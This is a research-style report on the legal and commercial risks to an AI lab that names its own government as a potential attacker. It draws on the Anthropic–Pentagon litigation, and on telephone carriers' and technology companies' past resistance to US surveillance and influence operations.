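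The courts also read the same incidents differently. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at one agency, and the majority treated this as evidence that it might fail the military. Lin wrote that the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The majority counted this in the government's favor, while Lin wrote that Amodei had since told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Once officials have decided not to trust a supplier, its minor technical problems could become evidence against it in the same way.

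Experts did not foresee this split. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) predicted on March 2 that Anthropic would win. It was right about the law in Lin's case but assumed that Hegseth was using only that law. No court had interpreted either law, and the only publicly known use of either was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. A lab planning to name its government as a security threat would have only slightly more evidence on which to base its own prediction.

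### Where the cases stand

Both rulings were in force in late November 2026. The Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under the second law, but agencies could not carry out Trump's order, and Hegseth could not enforce his wider ban. By mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, a step Steptoe considers necessary to apply the exclusion broadly. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, and in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected it to appeal the August ruling too.

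On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national-security officials supported the request, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security adviser Jake Sullivan. According to MeriTalk, they argued that Hegseth had announced the designation first and looked for reasons afterward. They wrote that a genuine assessment would identify a specific threat, weigh the consequences and consider alternatives before anyone acted.

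On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026). If the full court takes the case and adopts Henderson's reading, officials would need evidence of malice to use either law, and a critical sentence in a security framework would not be nearly enough.

### Clearances as a punishment

In a memorandum of April 9, 2025, Trump told agencies to suspend clearances at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company that employed Chris Krebs, pending a review of whether they served the national interest. The company had few clearances. Its shares fell about 7 percent the next day, but the Nasdaq index fell more than 4 percent, so the memorandum probably explains less than half of the drop.

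SentinelOne promised to cooperate with the review and did not sue, so no court decided whether a president may suspend clearances across a company because of what one employee said while in government. The direct penalty was small, but it was enough to keep other companies quiet. When reporters asked more than 30 large companies in the industry for comment, only one commented.

Law firms tested this question in court. In early 2025 Trump issued orders against several firms that had represented his opponents, employed people who had investigated him, or taken up causes he disliked. He told agencies to suspend the security clearances of the firms' staff, limit the staff's access to federal buildings, and require government contractors to disclose any business with the firms. The disclosure requirement threatened the most income. Perkins Coie told a court that its 15 largest clients, which brought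 in nearly a quarter of its revenue, held government contracts or competed for them.

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and between May and June 2025 four different judges struck down the orders against them. In the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell held that *Egan* did not protect the suspension of clearances, because the president had targeted a whole firm without assessing whether any individual could keep secrets. Nine other firms would probably have won too, but they made deals with the administration instead and promised a combined $940 million in free legal work.

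The government appealed all four rulings to the D.C. Circuit. In March 2026 it asked to drop the appeals, then changed its mind a day later. Howell's distinction would let an AI lab contest a blanket suspension, though not an individual one. But she is a trial judge, and the D.C. Circuit had already read *Egan* broadly in *Lee v. Garland*.

### A lab that lists its government

Suppose a lab earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon and holds a clearance. It publishes a security framework with this sentence: "Our controls must stop intelligence services, including those of the United States, from copying our weights." If the sentence infuriated an official, the lab's legal position would depend mostly on what the official did next.

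| Official response | The lab's position in court |
|---|---|
| Publicly orders agencies and contractors to drop the lab, and cites the sentence | Strong |
| Tells the lab's customers that they will lose government work unless they leave | Good, if a customer will testify |
| Cancels the contract, and an internal email cites the sentence | Fairly good, but the government can argue that distrust would disrupt the work |
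| Gives the next contract to a rival without comment | Weak |
| Withdraws the clearance after an ordinary review | Very weak |

The lab could easily show that its statement was protected speech, since whether intelligence agencies might steal powerful AI models is a matter of public concern. Proving that the government punished it for that statement would be harder. Anthropic had two social-media posts, a memo and a string of emails from the officials involved, and still lost in one of its two courts. A more careful official would leave much less evidence of motive.

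In one respect this lab would have a better case than Anthropic, because it has not refused the Pentagon anything. Officials therefore could not blame a failed negotiation, which is how the government won in Washington. They would need another reason, and the obvious one is the lab's security controls. An official could say that he doesn't object to the sentence but can't depend on a supplier whose engineers are building systems to keep his agency out.

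Under Lin's reasoning, a court should not accept the lab's statement that its own government is a security threat as grounds for distrusting the lab. Saying what it fears from the government is no evidence that the lab would sabotage a customer. Lin also refused to treat the government's dislike of a critic as a lack of trust.

The D.C. Circuit's approach is more dangerous for the lab. If a supplier can be a risk without bad intent, the government needs only a reasonable worry that the product might fail when the military needs it. A court might then treat the sentence as evidence alongside a technical problem or a slow response to an inspection. The sentence alone would probably not be enough, because the judges in the majority still treated criticism as protected and relied on what they saw as practical problems with Claude. This is a guess about how they would extend the decision, which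 the full court may still withdraw.

Officials could also make deleting the sentence a condition of the lab's next contract. The Supreme Court limited such conditions in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), which held that the government could not require health groups to adopt its official view of prostitution in order to receive funds for fighting AIDS. The government may restrict what a supplier does within a program it funds, but it may not use that money to control what the supplier says elsewhere. A framework that covers all of the lab's models is mostly speech outside the contract, but the Pentagon could reasonably insist on its own wording in a security plan written for its own systems.

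Even a lab that wins in court might wait a long time for relief. Perkins Coie obtained a temporary order six days after Trump targeted it, and a final ruling in about eight weeks. Anthropic waited 27 days for temporary relief in California and six months for a final ruling. In Washington it lost after 200 days. Over 200 days the invented lab would lose about $55 million in Pentagon revenue, and by then the department might have moved the work to a rival.

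The lab could probably not recover that money from anyone. Federal law generally lets a court stop an agency's illegal action but not award damages for it. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court also refused to let people sue federal officers personally for retaliating against their speech. A claim for breach of contract might recover some of the money, but the government usually reserves the right to end a contract at its convenience and pay only for the work already done.

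## Have telephone companies resisted their government and kept its business?

Several American telephone companies have secretly refused or questioned their government's demands for customer records, and all of them kept selling to federal agencies. The two that questioned the largest surveillance program continued to supply it with records throughout. One former chief executive claimed that the government punished his company by withholding contracts, but no court decided whether he was right. No carrier is known to have called its own government an attacker. These cases therefore support only a weak form of the reply, that a supplier can object quietly and keep the business.

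| Carrier | Demand | Response | Public at the time? | Government business afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, 2001 | NSA requests without a court order | Refused | No, until 2006 | Allegedly lost NSA work; won a large civilian contract in 2007 |
| AT&T, 2003–2013 | NSA access to internet and phone traffic | Cooperated closely | No | Won large contracts |
| Sprint, 2009–2010 | Secret court orders for bulk call records | Questioned the legal basis, then dropped the matter | No, until 2014 | No known loss |
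| Verizon, 2014 | Secret court orders for bulk call records | Went to court and lost | No, for three months | No known loss |
| AT&T, 2023 | Subpoena for two lawmakers' campaign phone records | Raised a constitutional question and handed over nothing | No, until 2025 | No known loss |
| Verizon, 2023 | Subpoena for 12 phone numbers, some of them lawmakers' | Complied | No, until 2025 | No known loss, but senators investigated |
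| Vodafone, 2014 | Demands from 29 governments | Complied where the law required it, and published a report | Yes, in part | No known loss in Britain, its home country |

### Qwest and the missing NSA contract

Qwest was the main telephone company in much of the western United States. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later said that the NSA approached him at a meeting on February 27, 2001, and that he turned the agency down because Qwest's top lawyer thought the request illegal. Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged* reports his claim that the government then withdrew a $200 million contract. The NSA was about to hand much of its ordinary computing to private companies under a program called Groundbreaker, and Qwest hoped for a share. In July 2001 the agency chose others, according to CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?*

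Nacchio said he refused the NSA again after the September 11 attacks. Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records* quotes his lawyer, who said the agency wanted customers' call records and did not want to use "any legal process" to get them. The content of the agency's February request is less certain. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007) says it was also for call records, but the government blacked out the details in the court papers.

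The claim came up because prosecutors accused Nacchio of selling Qwest shares in early 2001 while hiding bad news about the company's revenue. He wanted to tell the jury that he had been optimistic because he expected secret government contracts. The trial judge excluded the classified evidence. In April 2007 the jury convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading, and he received a six-year sentence.

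In an opinion by McConnell (2008), an appeals court agreed that the classified evidence was irrelevant. In a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *So Much for Relying on Valleywag* (2008), the court explained that an insider who has important information he cannot disclose must not trade at all, so secret good news does not excuse trading on secret bad news. Nacchio could therefore have been right about everything the NSA did and still been guilty, so the courts had no reason to find out whether the agency had punished Qwest. In the same opinion, the court ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly excluded an expert witness, but it changed its mind and upheld the conviction in February 2009, according to FindLaw's *US v. Nacchio* (2009).

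Henson (2007), in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*, described newly unsealed documents in which the government denied any link between the refusal and the lost contracts. The lead prosecutor called Nacchio's version "a lie", according to a newspaper summary in *Did Nacchio Lie or Just Misunderstand* (2007), a post on the national-security blog emptywheel. After reading the available filings, emptywheel concluded in *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio* that nobody seemed to deny that the NSA had asked for something Qwest's lawyer considered illegal. It remained unclear whether Qwest lost Groundbreaker because of its refusal.

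There seems to be good evidence that Qwest refused the NSA's request, but no proof that the agency retaliated by withholding contracts. Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, was facing prison and had a strong reason to allege retaliation, and the NSA had an equally strong reason to deny it. The agency may have preferred the other bidders.

Even if Nacchio was right, Qwest could bear the loss. It reported revenue of nearly $20 billion for 2001, so a $200 million contract was worth about 1 percent of one year's sales, or less if the work was spread over several years. The rest of the government didn't shut Qwest out either. The refusal became public in May 2006, and in March 2007 the General Services Administration (GSA) chose Qwest, AT&T and Verizon as the three suppliers for the main part of Networx, a ten-year program for federal phone and data services. The GSA may not have cared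 what Qwest had told the NSA. A supplier that offends one agency can still do well with another, unless the White House tells all agencies to act together, as it did with Anthropic.

### AT&T's cooperation

AT&T is the obvious comparison, because it reportedly gave the NSA more help than any other carrier. *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T’s ‘Extreme Willingness to Help’*, by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, describes a decades-long partnership, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. According to DW's *AT&T 'key partner in NSA spying'* (2015), the company helped the agency spy on all internet traffic at the United Nations headquarters in New York, even though the UN was an AT&T customer. NSA staff were reminded in one document to be polite when visiting AT&T's buildings, because this was "a partnership, not a contractual relationship".

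The documents do not name AT&T, as KQED points out. The reporters identified the company from other evidence. For example, an undersea cable in the NSA program broke in the 2011 Japanese earthquake and returned to service on the same date as a cable AT&T operated. Former intelligence officials also confirmed the identification, which makes it fairly strong, though neither AT&T nor the NSA has acknowledged it.

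Both Qwest, which refused the NSA, and AT&T, which helped it, won Networx contracts. In 2017 AT&T also won the 25-year contract to build FirstNet, a national network for emergency services, which came with $6.5 billion in federal money and valuable radio spectrum. The award doesn't show that cooperation helped AT&T, because the company owns one of the country's largest networks and would have been a leading candidate anyway. If the NSA rewards companies that help it, it probably does so through classified contracts that outsiders can't count.

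Cooperating with the government also carried legal risk. Customers sued AT&T in 2006 over its reported role in warrantless surveillance, and the company depended on Congress to end such suits by granting carriers immunity in 2008.

### Two secret objections to bulk call records

From 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and oversees some NSA surveillance, ordered large carriers to hand over their customers' call records every day. The records covered the numbers dialed and the length of each call, but not what anyone said.

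In 2009 Sprint told the government that it thought the program might be illegal. Its lawyer, Michael Sussmann, had prepared a long legal challenge, according to an early version of a Washington Post story saved by News Sniffer, which tracks changes to news articles. The Hill's *Revealed* reports that the court let officials explain the program's legal basis to Sprint in 2010 and gave the company extra time to decide, "in the parties' mutual interests in avoiding litigation". Sprint then dropped its objection. It never filed the challenge and kept handing over the records, according to Nakashima's *U.S. revealed secret legal basis for NSA program to Sprint, documents show*.

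The court papers conceal the company's name, but officials who spoke anonymously identified it to the Post as Sprint. One version of the story calls Sprint "the only firm" to demand the legal reasoning. Another, quoted in Benton Institute's *US revealed secret legal basis for NSA program to Sprint, documents show*, says only that it was believed to be "one of the only firms", so other carriers may have asked similar questions.

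Sprint's questions became public partly because Sprint wanted them to. The surveillance court said in an opinion released in 2013 that no company had challenged an order. According to News Sniffer's later copy of the story, a US official said that Sprint thought this unfair, and the company pressed for the release of records that showed otherwise. By then Snowden had exposed the program and customers were asking what their carriers had done about it, so Sprint had more to gain from a reputation for resistance than it had in 2009.

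In December 2013 a federal judge in Washington, Richard Leon, ruled in a case brought by Verizon customers that the program probably violated the Constitution. Verizon then went further and petitioned the surveillance court on January 22, 2014, to decide whether the court's latest order to the company could stand after that ruling. On March 20 Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled that it could. She relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 case in which the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional protection for the numbers they dial. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 14-01 Opinion and Order* (2014), Verizon had obeyed this order and all the earlier ones.

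The petition may not have been much of a challenge. emptywheel's *The Verizon Publicity Stunt, Mosaic Theory, and Collective Fourth Amendment Rights* (2014) argues that Verizon mostly asked whether the court had already considered Leon's opinion. The company's lawyers might well have filed the petition to protect it from its customers, by showing that it had checked before obeying an order that another judge thought unconstitutional.

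Verizon could not have announced its petition, because the law required the company to file it under seal. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Application of the FBI for an Order Requiring the Production* records that the court released censored copies on April 25. These copies also conceal the company's name, and the Post again reported it, citing people who knew about the case. The identification is a little firmer than Sprint's because Snowden had already leaked an order under the program addressed to a Verizon subsidiary.

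Neither company is known to have lost federal business over its objection. The Justice Department did sue Sprint in March 2014, alleging that it overcharged the government for wiretaps from 2007 to 2010. Sprint paid $15.5 million to settle, and no public evidence connects the suit to its questions about the NSA program.

The government had little reason to retaliate, because it got all the records it wanted. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the program. The American Civil Liberties Union brought that case, so the carriers didn't risk retaliation or get credit for the ruling.

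Qwest's position in 2001 was different because the NSA had no court order. Officials can let a judge decide when a company contests an order, but if it turns down a voluntary request, they can only persuade it, find another supplier, or put pressure on it through its contracts. Qwest was the only carrier to turn down such a request and the only one to allege retaliation. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is much more like Qwest's refusal than Verizon's petition.

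### Lawmakers' phone records

In more recent cases, two parts of the government wanted opposite things. Since 2020, the US Senate's contracts for its members' phone service have required the big carriers to tell it when anyone demands its records. In a letter to other senators, Wyden (2025) reported that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile had all failed to set up a way to do this, probably in breach of those contracts. One of them, which he did not name, had given Senate data to law enforcement without telling the Senate. All three said they had since fixed the problem for lines the Senate pays for.

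Many senators also use campaign or personal phones, which the contracts don't cover. T-Mobile agreed to give notice for those lines if the Senate identified them, while AT&T and Verizon did not. Google Fi Wireless, US Mobile and Cape told Wyden's staff that they notified every customer whenever the law allowed, and Wyden urged his colleagues to consider switching carriers. Cape has worked with the US Navy, so at least one small carrier has been able to promise its customers notice and still sell to the military.

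In late 2025 senators learned that Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted Donald Trump, had demanded lawmakers' phone records in 2023. AT&T and Verizon had responded differently. In May 2023 AT&T's lawyers noticed that one subpoena covered the campaign accounts of two members of Congress, and they asked Smith's office in writing how it fitted with the Speech or Debate Clause, which protects lawmakers' legislative work. According to *Testimony of David R. McAtee II* (2026), by AT&T's general counsel, the office never replied or pursued the subpoena, so AT&T handed over nothing. McAtee also admitted that the company had obeyed two earlier subpoenas for lawmakers' personal accounts. Those subpoenas listed only phone numbers, and the names on the accounts were so common that staff didn't recognize them.

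Verizon complied with a subpoena for call records from 12 phone numbers, covering January 4 to 7, 2021. Miller (2026) said in *Testimony of Chris Miller* that the company had no process for spotting lawmakers' numbers and that a judge had forbidden it to tell the customers. Two of the numbers were official Senate lines, according to Senator Hyde-Smith's office. Verizon blamed its failures on "human error", which did not satisfy senators. It has since promised to consult senior managers before it releases a lawmaker's records, and to fight any such secrecy order in court.

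The kind of resistance AT&T has shown is routine. McAtee said that the company receives more than 1,000 legal demands a day and rejects or does not answer about a third of them, at least in part. Police and prosecutors expect some of their demands to be refused, so a refusal is very different from calling the police a threat.

The political consequences also came late and were unexpected. By the time the subpoenas became public, Trump was president again and his party controlled the Senate. AT&T had obstructed a prosecutor the new government despised, while Verizon had to apologize for obeying him. An AI lab that listed its government as a possible attacker might similarly annoy one administration and please the next, though it would probably be unwise to count on either reaction.

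### Vodafone's report on government access

Vodafone, a British company, came closest to describing governments as intruders. Its *Law Enforcement Disclosure report*, published in June 2014, covered the 29 countries where it had received demands over the previous year. In most of them, Vodafone controlled the wiretapping equipment and acted only when it received a demand. But in "a small number of countries" the law gave agencies a permanent connection of their own, so they could listen to customers without asking or telling Vodafone. Access Now, a digital-rights group, cites the Guardian's figure of about six countries.

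An agency with its own connection to the network can do much of what a spy who had broken in could. Vodafone asked governments to change the laws that permit such connections, but it did not call the agencies attackers or say which countries it meant. It explained that if it disobeyed, governments could take away its license and its employees might go to prison.

Vodafone's report gave the company's own count of wiretap demands for only two countries, the Czech Republic and Spain. For 11 others, including the United Kingdom, Vodafone said that publishing a figure would be unlawful. British law prohibited it from revealing that any wiretap warrant existed, so it could disclose less about its home government than about Spain's. In November 2014 Channel 4 News, using Snowden's documents, reported that Cable & Wireless, which Vodafone had bought two years earlier, had helped British intelligence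 tap undersea cables. Vodafone's report did not mention this, and the law would probably have prevented it from doing so.

### Did any carrier name its government?

Carriers have named their governments as a threat only mildly, by publishing how many demands for customer data they receive. Verizon published its first count in January 2014, the month of its secret petition, and AT&T followed in February. Both were major federal suppliers, and neither seems to have suffered for it. But the counts could not reveal the bulk orders, which customers most wanted to know about. Nacchio came closest to accusing the government, but he did so as a criminal defendant, years after leaving Qwest.

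All four American acts of resistance were secret when they happened. Qwest's refusal took about five years to become public, and AT&T's letter to Smith's office took more than two. Only these two acts kept any records from the government, while Sprint's and Verizon's resistance changed nothing. Secrecy may be part of the reason the carriers faced only light consequences. Smith's office could drop AT&T's question without embarrassment because the public didn't know about it, whereas the Pentagon would have had to back down in public to give Anthropic what it wanted.

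Carriers are also harder to replace than AI labs. Only a few companies own a national telephone network, and a government can't easily switch to another. Officials have less reason to put up with a lab that annoys them. The Pentagon soon found other suppliers after it fell out with Anthropic.

### The cases nobody knows about

These cases are a poor sample, because each became public through something unusual: an insider-trading trial, a huge leak, or a Senate controlled by the prosecutor's enemies. If a carrier quietly refused the NSA in 2002, the public may never have heard, whether the agency gave up or the carrier lost a contract as a result. Executives who know about a classified request generally can't discuss it, and a company that loses a contract to a competitor may not know that it has been punished. Some of the evidence was never meant for outsiders. The NSA Office of the Inspector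 General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009), an internal history of the agency's warrantless surveillance, was top secret until it leaked.

Cases that never became public could change the answer in either direction. Suppose 20 companies refused secret requests and the government punished 10 of them, but only four of the refusals became public. If one of those four companies was punished, the rate of punishment would appear to be a quarter instead of half. If three were punished, it would appear to be three-quarters. Companies that want more government work have a reason to keep quiet about being punished, so the known cases may well make resistance look safer than it is.

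## Have technology suppliers named their own government as an attacker?

American technology companies have accused their own government of tapping their cables, tampering with their products and running fake accounts on their services, and later won defense business. Google in 2013 and Meta in 2022 made the clearest accusations. But most of these companies spoke up only after leaks or news reports had exposed the conduct, and nearly all hedged. No company seems to have listed the US government as a possible attacker in a standing security policy, so an AI lab that did would go further than any of them.

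| Company | What it said | Did it name the US government? | Later defense business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2013 | Government snooping may be an "advanced persistent threat" | No, only "some governments" | Large support and cloud contracts |
| Google, 2013 | The government seems to have tapped its private cables | Yes | Cloud and AI contracts |
| Cisco, 2014 | The NSA has reportedly tampered with its equipment | Yes, as an allegation | Continued sales |
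| Symantec, 2017 | One group wrote both the leaked CIA tools and those used on 40 targets | No | Continued sales |
| Google, 2021 | Skilled hackers were using 11 unknown software flaws | No | Cloud and AI contracts |
| Graphika, 2022 | Pro-Western campaigns were "of unclear origin" | No | A military research award, apparently |
| Meta, 2022 | Fake accounts had links to people in or near the US military | Very nearly | AI models and military headsets |

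### Microsoft's "advanced persistent threat"

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish NSA files that Edward Snowden had leaked. One of the first described PRISM, a program that obtained data from technology companies under legal orders, and later ones described secret taps on the companies' private cables. That December, Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, wrote in *Protecting customer data from government snooping* (2013) that such snooping "potentially now constitutes an 'advanced persistent threat.'" Security professionals use the phrase for skilled attackers, usually working for a foreign state, who stay hidden in a network for months.

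Smith's post never mentioned the United States or the NSA. He wrote of "some governments", qualified the allegations with "if true", and said Microsoft had no direct evidence of unauthorized government access to its customers' data. Readers had little doubt whom he meant, partly because he ended with an appeal to the Constitution. Business Insider treated the post as an attack on US surveillance and noted that Smith had suggested in July that PRISM was unconstitutional.

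The post comes close to listing Microsoft's own government as a threat, because Smith put governments in a category of attackers instead of accusing one of a particular theft. He also offered government customers more opportunity to inspect Microsoft's source code for back doors. Microsoft evidently saw no contradiction in reassuring governments as customers while encrypting its traffic against them.

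Smith promised that Microsoft would contest secrecy orders in court and object when governments demanded data stored in other countries, and the company did both. On the day of his post, a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, accepted a finding of contempt so that it could appeal, and won in 2016. In March 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, with Microsoft's support. The act requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it, so the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

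In April 2016 Microsoft also sued the Justice Department over secrecy orders. It had counted 2,576 of these orders in 18 months, about two-thirds of them with no end date. It dropped the suit in October 2017, after the department told prosecutors to limit such orders.

The Pentagon kept buying from Microsoft throughout. In early 2016 it decided to move about four million computers to Windows 10. That December, while the secrecy suit was still pending, it gave Microsoft a technical-support contract worth up to $927 million. In October 2019 Microsoft won JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon, the losing bidder. In December 2022 Microsoft won a share of the $9 billion contract that replaced it.

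Amazon's challenge makes the 2019 award less reassuring. The company claimed that President Trump had steered the contract away from it because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos, who owned the Washington Post. The Pentagon canceled the contract before any court decided whether that was true. If Amazon was right, a newspaper's criticism of the president affected a huge Pentagon award. An official may well take that kind of criticism more personally than Microsoft's criticism of government surveillance.

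### Google's outrage and its later discretion

In September 2013, HeraldNet's *Google tries to thwart Internet spying* reported that Google was hurrying to encrypt the traffic between its data centers. Google had approved the project in 2012 and sped it up after the PRISM reports. Eric Grosse, Google's head of security engineering, called the situation "an arms race" and said government agencies were "among the most skilled players in this game." The newspaper paraphrased company officials as saying they wanted to thwart both the NSA and foreign intelligence agencies. A lab could make almost the same statement in its security framework, although Google's officials made theirs in an interview.

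In late October 2013, the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data from the private links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. *Google 'outraged' over NSA datacentre hack* quotes David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer: "We are outraged at the lengths to which the government seems to have gone". He was accusing his own government of a specific operation, hedged only by "seems". Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA* (2013) reports that Google's security engineers criticized the NSA far more rudely on Google Plus, the company's social network, and announced that the traffic was now encrypted.

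Google later chose to stay out of some defense work. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage. The company let that contract expire and withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract. It won a share of a CIA cloud contract in 2020 and of another Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, so neither agency seems to have held the 2013 statement against it.

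Google was more discreet in 2021, when nobody had leaked anything. Two of its security teams found and published 11 previously unknown flaws that a skilled group was using to break into Android, Windows and Apple devices. MIT Technology Review then revealed that the group worked for a Western government. Publishing the flaws ended a counterterrorism operation after nine months, according to *Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center.

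BGR wrote that Google "did not point any fingers". One of the two teams never says who is behind an attack, but the other normally does, according to a passage from the magazine quoted in Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation*. *Google's top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation* (corbet, 2021) quotes the company's justification that other hackers would eventually use the same flaws, so it was right to fix them whoever was using them now.

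The government involved was apparently a US ally, so Google probably wasn't protecting its own government. Google may have been unsure who the hackers were, or worried about endangering people involved in the operation. It fixed the problem both times, but it accused a Western government only in 2013, after newspapers had already done so.

### Cisco's letter to the president

Cisco makes equipment that carries much of the internet's traffic. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published photographs of NSA employees opening a Cisco box. Schneier (2015) explains in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that the agency was intercepting equipment on its way to customers and installing eavesdropping implants. In one case an implant contacted the NSA after several months, and the agency used it to explore the customer's network.

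Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama about NSA surveillance in a letter dated May 15, according to Scuiletti (2014), in *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*. "We simply cannot operate this way," he wrote, as quoted in Silicon UK's *Cisco’s Chambers Writes To Obama Over NSA Spying*. He wrote about what would follow "if" the alleged NSA interceptions had happened. He also described the problem as one for the whole industry, according to SecurityWeek's *Cisco’s John Chambers Complains to Obama Over NSA’s Spying Practices*. Days later, he told reporters at a company conference that countries needed "rules of the road" against tampering with supply chains, according to Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes* (2014).

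Chambers was asking the president for help, which is easier for officials to accept than a public accusation. But by March 2015 Cisco was also shipping some sensitive orders to addresses with no connection to the buyer, to make it harder for an agency to pick out a target's equipment. Few suppliers have described a defense aimed so directly at their own government. The Pentagon kept using Cisco's equipment, and nothing public suggests that it bought less because of the complaint, though outsiders can't easily total the sales because it buys much of the equipment through resellers.

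### Reports on US operations

Security companies often publish what they know about hacking groups, but American companies rarely write about American groups. Symantec, then one of the largest security companies, came close to naming its own government in April 2017. It reported that a group it called Longhorn had broken into at least 40 targets in at least 16 countries. WikiLeaks had published files on the CIA's hacking tools a month earlier, and Symantec said Longhorn's tools matched the ones in the files so closely that the same group must be responsible for both. Symantec never wrote that the group was the CIA, but readers could easily infer it.

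Symantec had been blocking Longhorn's tools for about three years by then and had noticed signs that the group was North American. Before the leak, it may not have known enough to say more. It kept selling to federal agencies until 2019, when the chipmaker Broadcom bought its corporate-security business and the Symantec name.

Meta named the US military much more directly, but only after trying to settle the matter privately. According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), Facebook executives warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that their staff had easily spotted its fake accounts, some of which were attacking China's Covid vaccine and medical aid. The military asked Facebook to leave the accounts up, saying many were used for counterterrorism. It promised to stop the Covid propaganda, and some of the accounts stayed online.

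The propaganda continued, so Facebook complained to the new Biden administration in early 2021. The White House ordered the military to stop that spring. Facebook had known for at least half a year that its government was deceiving its users, but it had told only the government.

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts and gave the data to outside researchers. The accounts had promoted US interests in the Middle East and Central Asia for almost five years, with little success (the average tweet received 0.49 likes). Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) called the covert campaigns "of unclear origin", although Twitter had named the US and Great Britain as presumptive countries of origin and Meta had named the US. The Stanford Internet Observatory's summary, also titled *Unheard Voice*, says the operation "likely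 originated in the United States", which could equally refer to a private company or the government.

Twitter may have known more than it published. An internal document seen by Reuters traced more than 150 fake accounts to contractors and staff of Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East and Central Asia.

In September 2022 the Washington Post tied some of the activity to the military and reported a Pentagon review. A spokesman confirmed the review but would not confirm or deny that the military ran the accounts, according to AFP's *Is the Pentagon using Twitter for disinformation?* (2022). Two months later Meta (2022) announced that it had found links to "individuals associated with the US military". The announcement does not make clear whether these people were acting under orders, and the full version, Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022),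 is no more specific.

Still, Meta listed the American network first, ahead of one from China and one from Russia. AI labs have never done anything similar in their threat reports. Meta could treat this as routine because the American network had broken an existing rule against deceptive campaigns, "whether they are foreign or domestic."

The Pentagon did not publicly retaliate. Complaints had already led it to begin an internal review in late 2021, and it later limited its commanders' freedom to run such operations without an ambassador's approval. Its audit criticized the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for hiding the accounts badly. The military evidently forgave the contractor for embarrassing it, since General Dynamics IT won $493 million in February 2024 to continue providing secret influence services.

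Meta sold little to the military in 2022, so it had little military business to lose. It opened its Llama models to defense agencies in 2024 and began developing headsets with Anduril in 2025. In June 2025 its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, accepted a commission in the Army Reserve. Meta's case shows that a company can name the military and become a supplier two years later, but not that an established supplier can safely do the same.

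Graphika, a social media analysis company, seems to have had defense business at the time. inknowvation's *Advanced social network engagement effectiveness monitoring*, a copy of a federal award record, shows that the Air Force paid Octant Data, a New York company, $48,736 in 2021 to study Chinese influence campaigns and ways to counter them. The project description presents Graphika's software as the technology, so the two companies are probably connected. In May 2023, about eight months after the study of pro-Western accounts, Special Operations Command gave Octant $1,247,535 to measure how well online campaigns reach their audiences.

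That income could explain why the study was so cautious about who ran the accounts. But the researchers had good reason to be cautious whoever paid them, because Twitter and Meta had not shared their technical evidence. Graphika embarrassed the military by publishing the study, and the military apparently kept paying the company.

### Foreign customers as a reason to speak

The companies that spoke out in 2013 and 2014 were worried about foreign sales. Cisco said in May 2014 that customers in some developing economies had delayed purchases because of the NSA scandal. Its orders had already fallen by 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia in the quarter ending in October 2013, though weak economies also hurt demand.

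In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud providers could lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. The lower figure is based on their losing about a tenth of the foreign market to competitors, and the higher one on their losing a fifth. Forrester, a research firm, estimated that a broader group of companies could lose $180 billion by 2016.

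These figures were forecasts, and the industry grew quickly anyway. Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2016, to about $12 billion. Cisco's total revenue fell 3 percent in its 2014 fiscal year and recovered in the next. Forrester later reduced its estimate, but the think tank said in 2015 that losses would probably exceed its own upper estimate.

Some customers did leave. Germany's interior ministry, for example, said in 2014 that it would end its contract with Verizon. But Synergy Research Group estimates that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent in 2022, so distrust of the US government didn't drive the market away from American suppliers.

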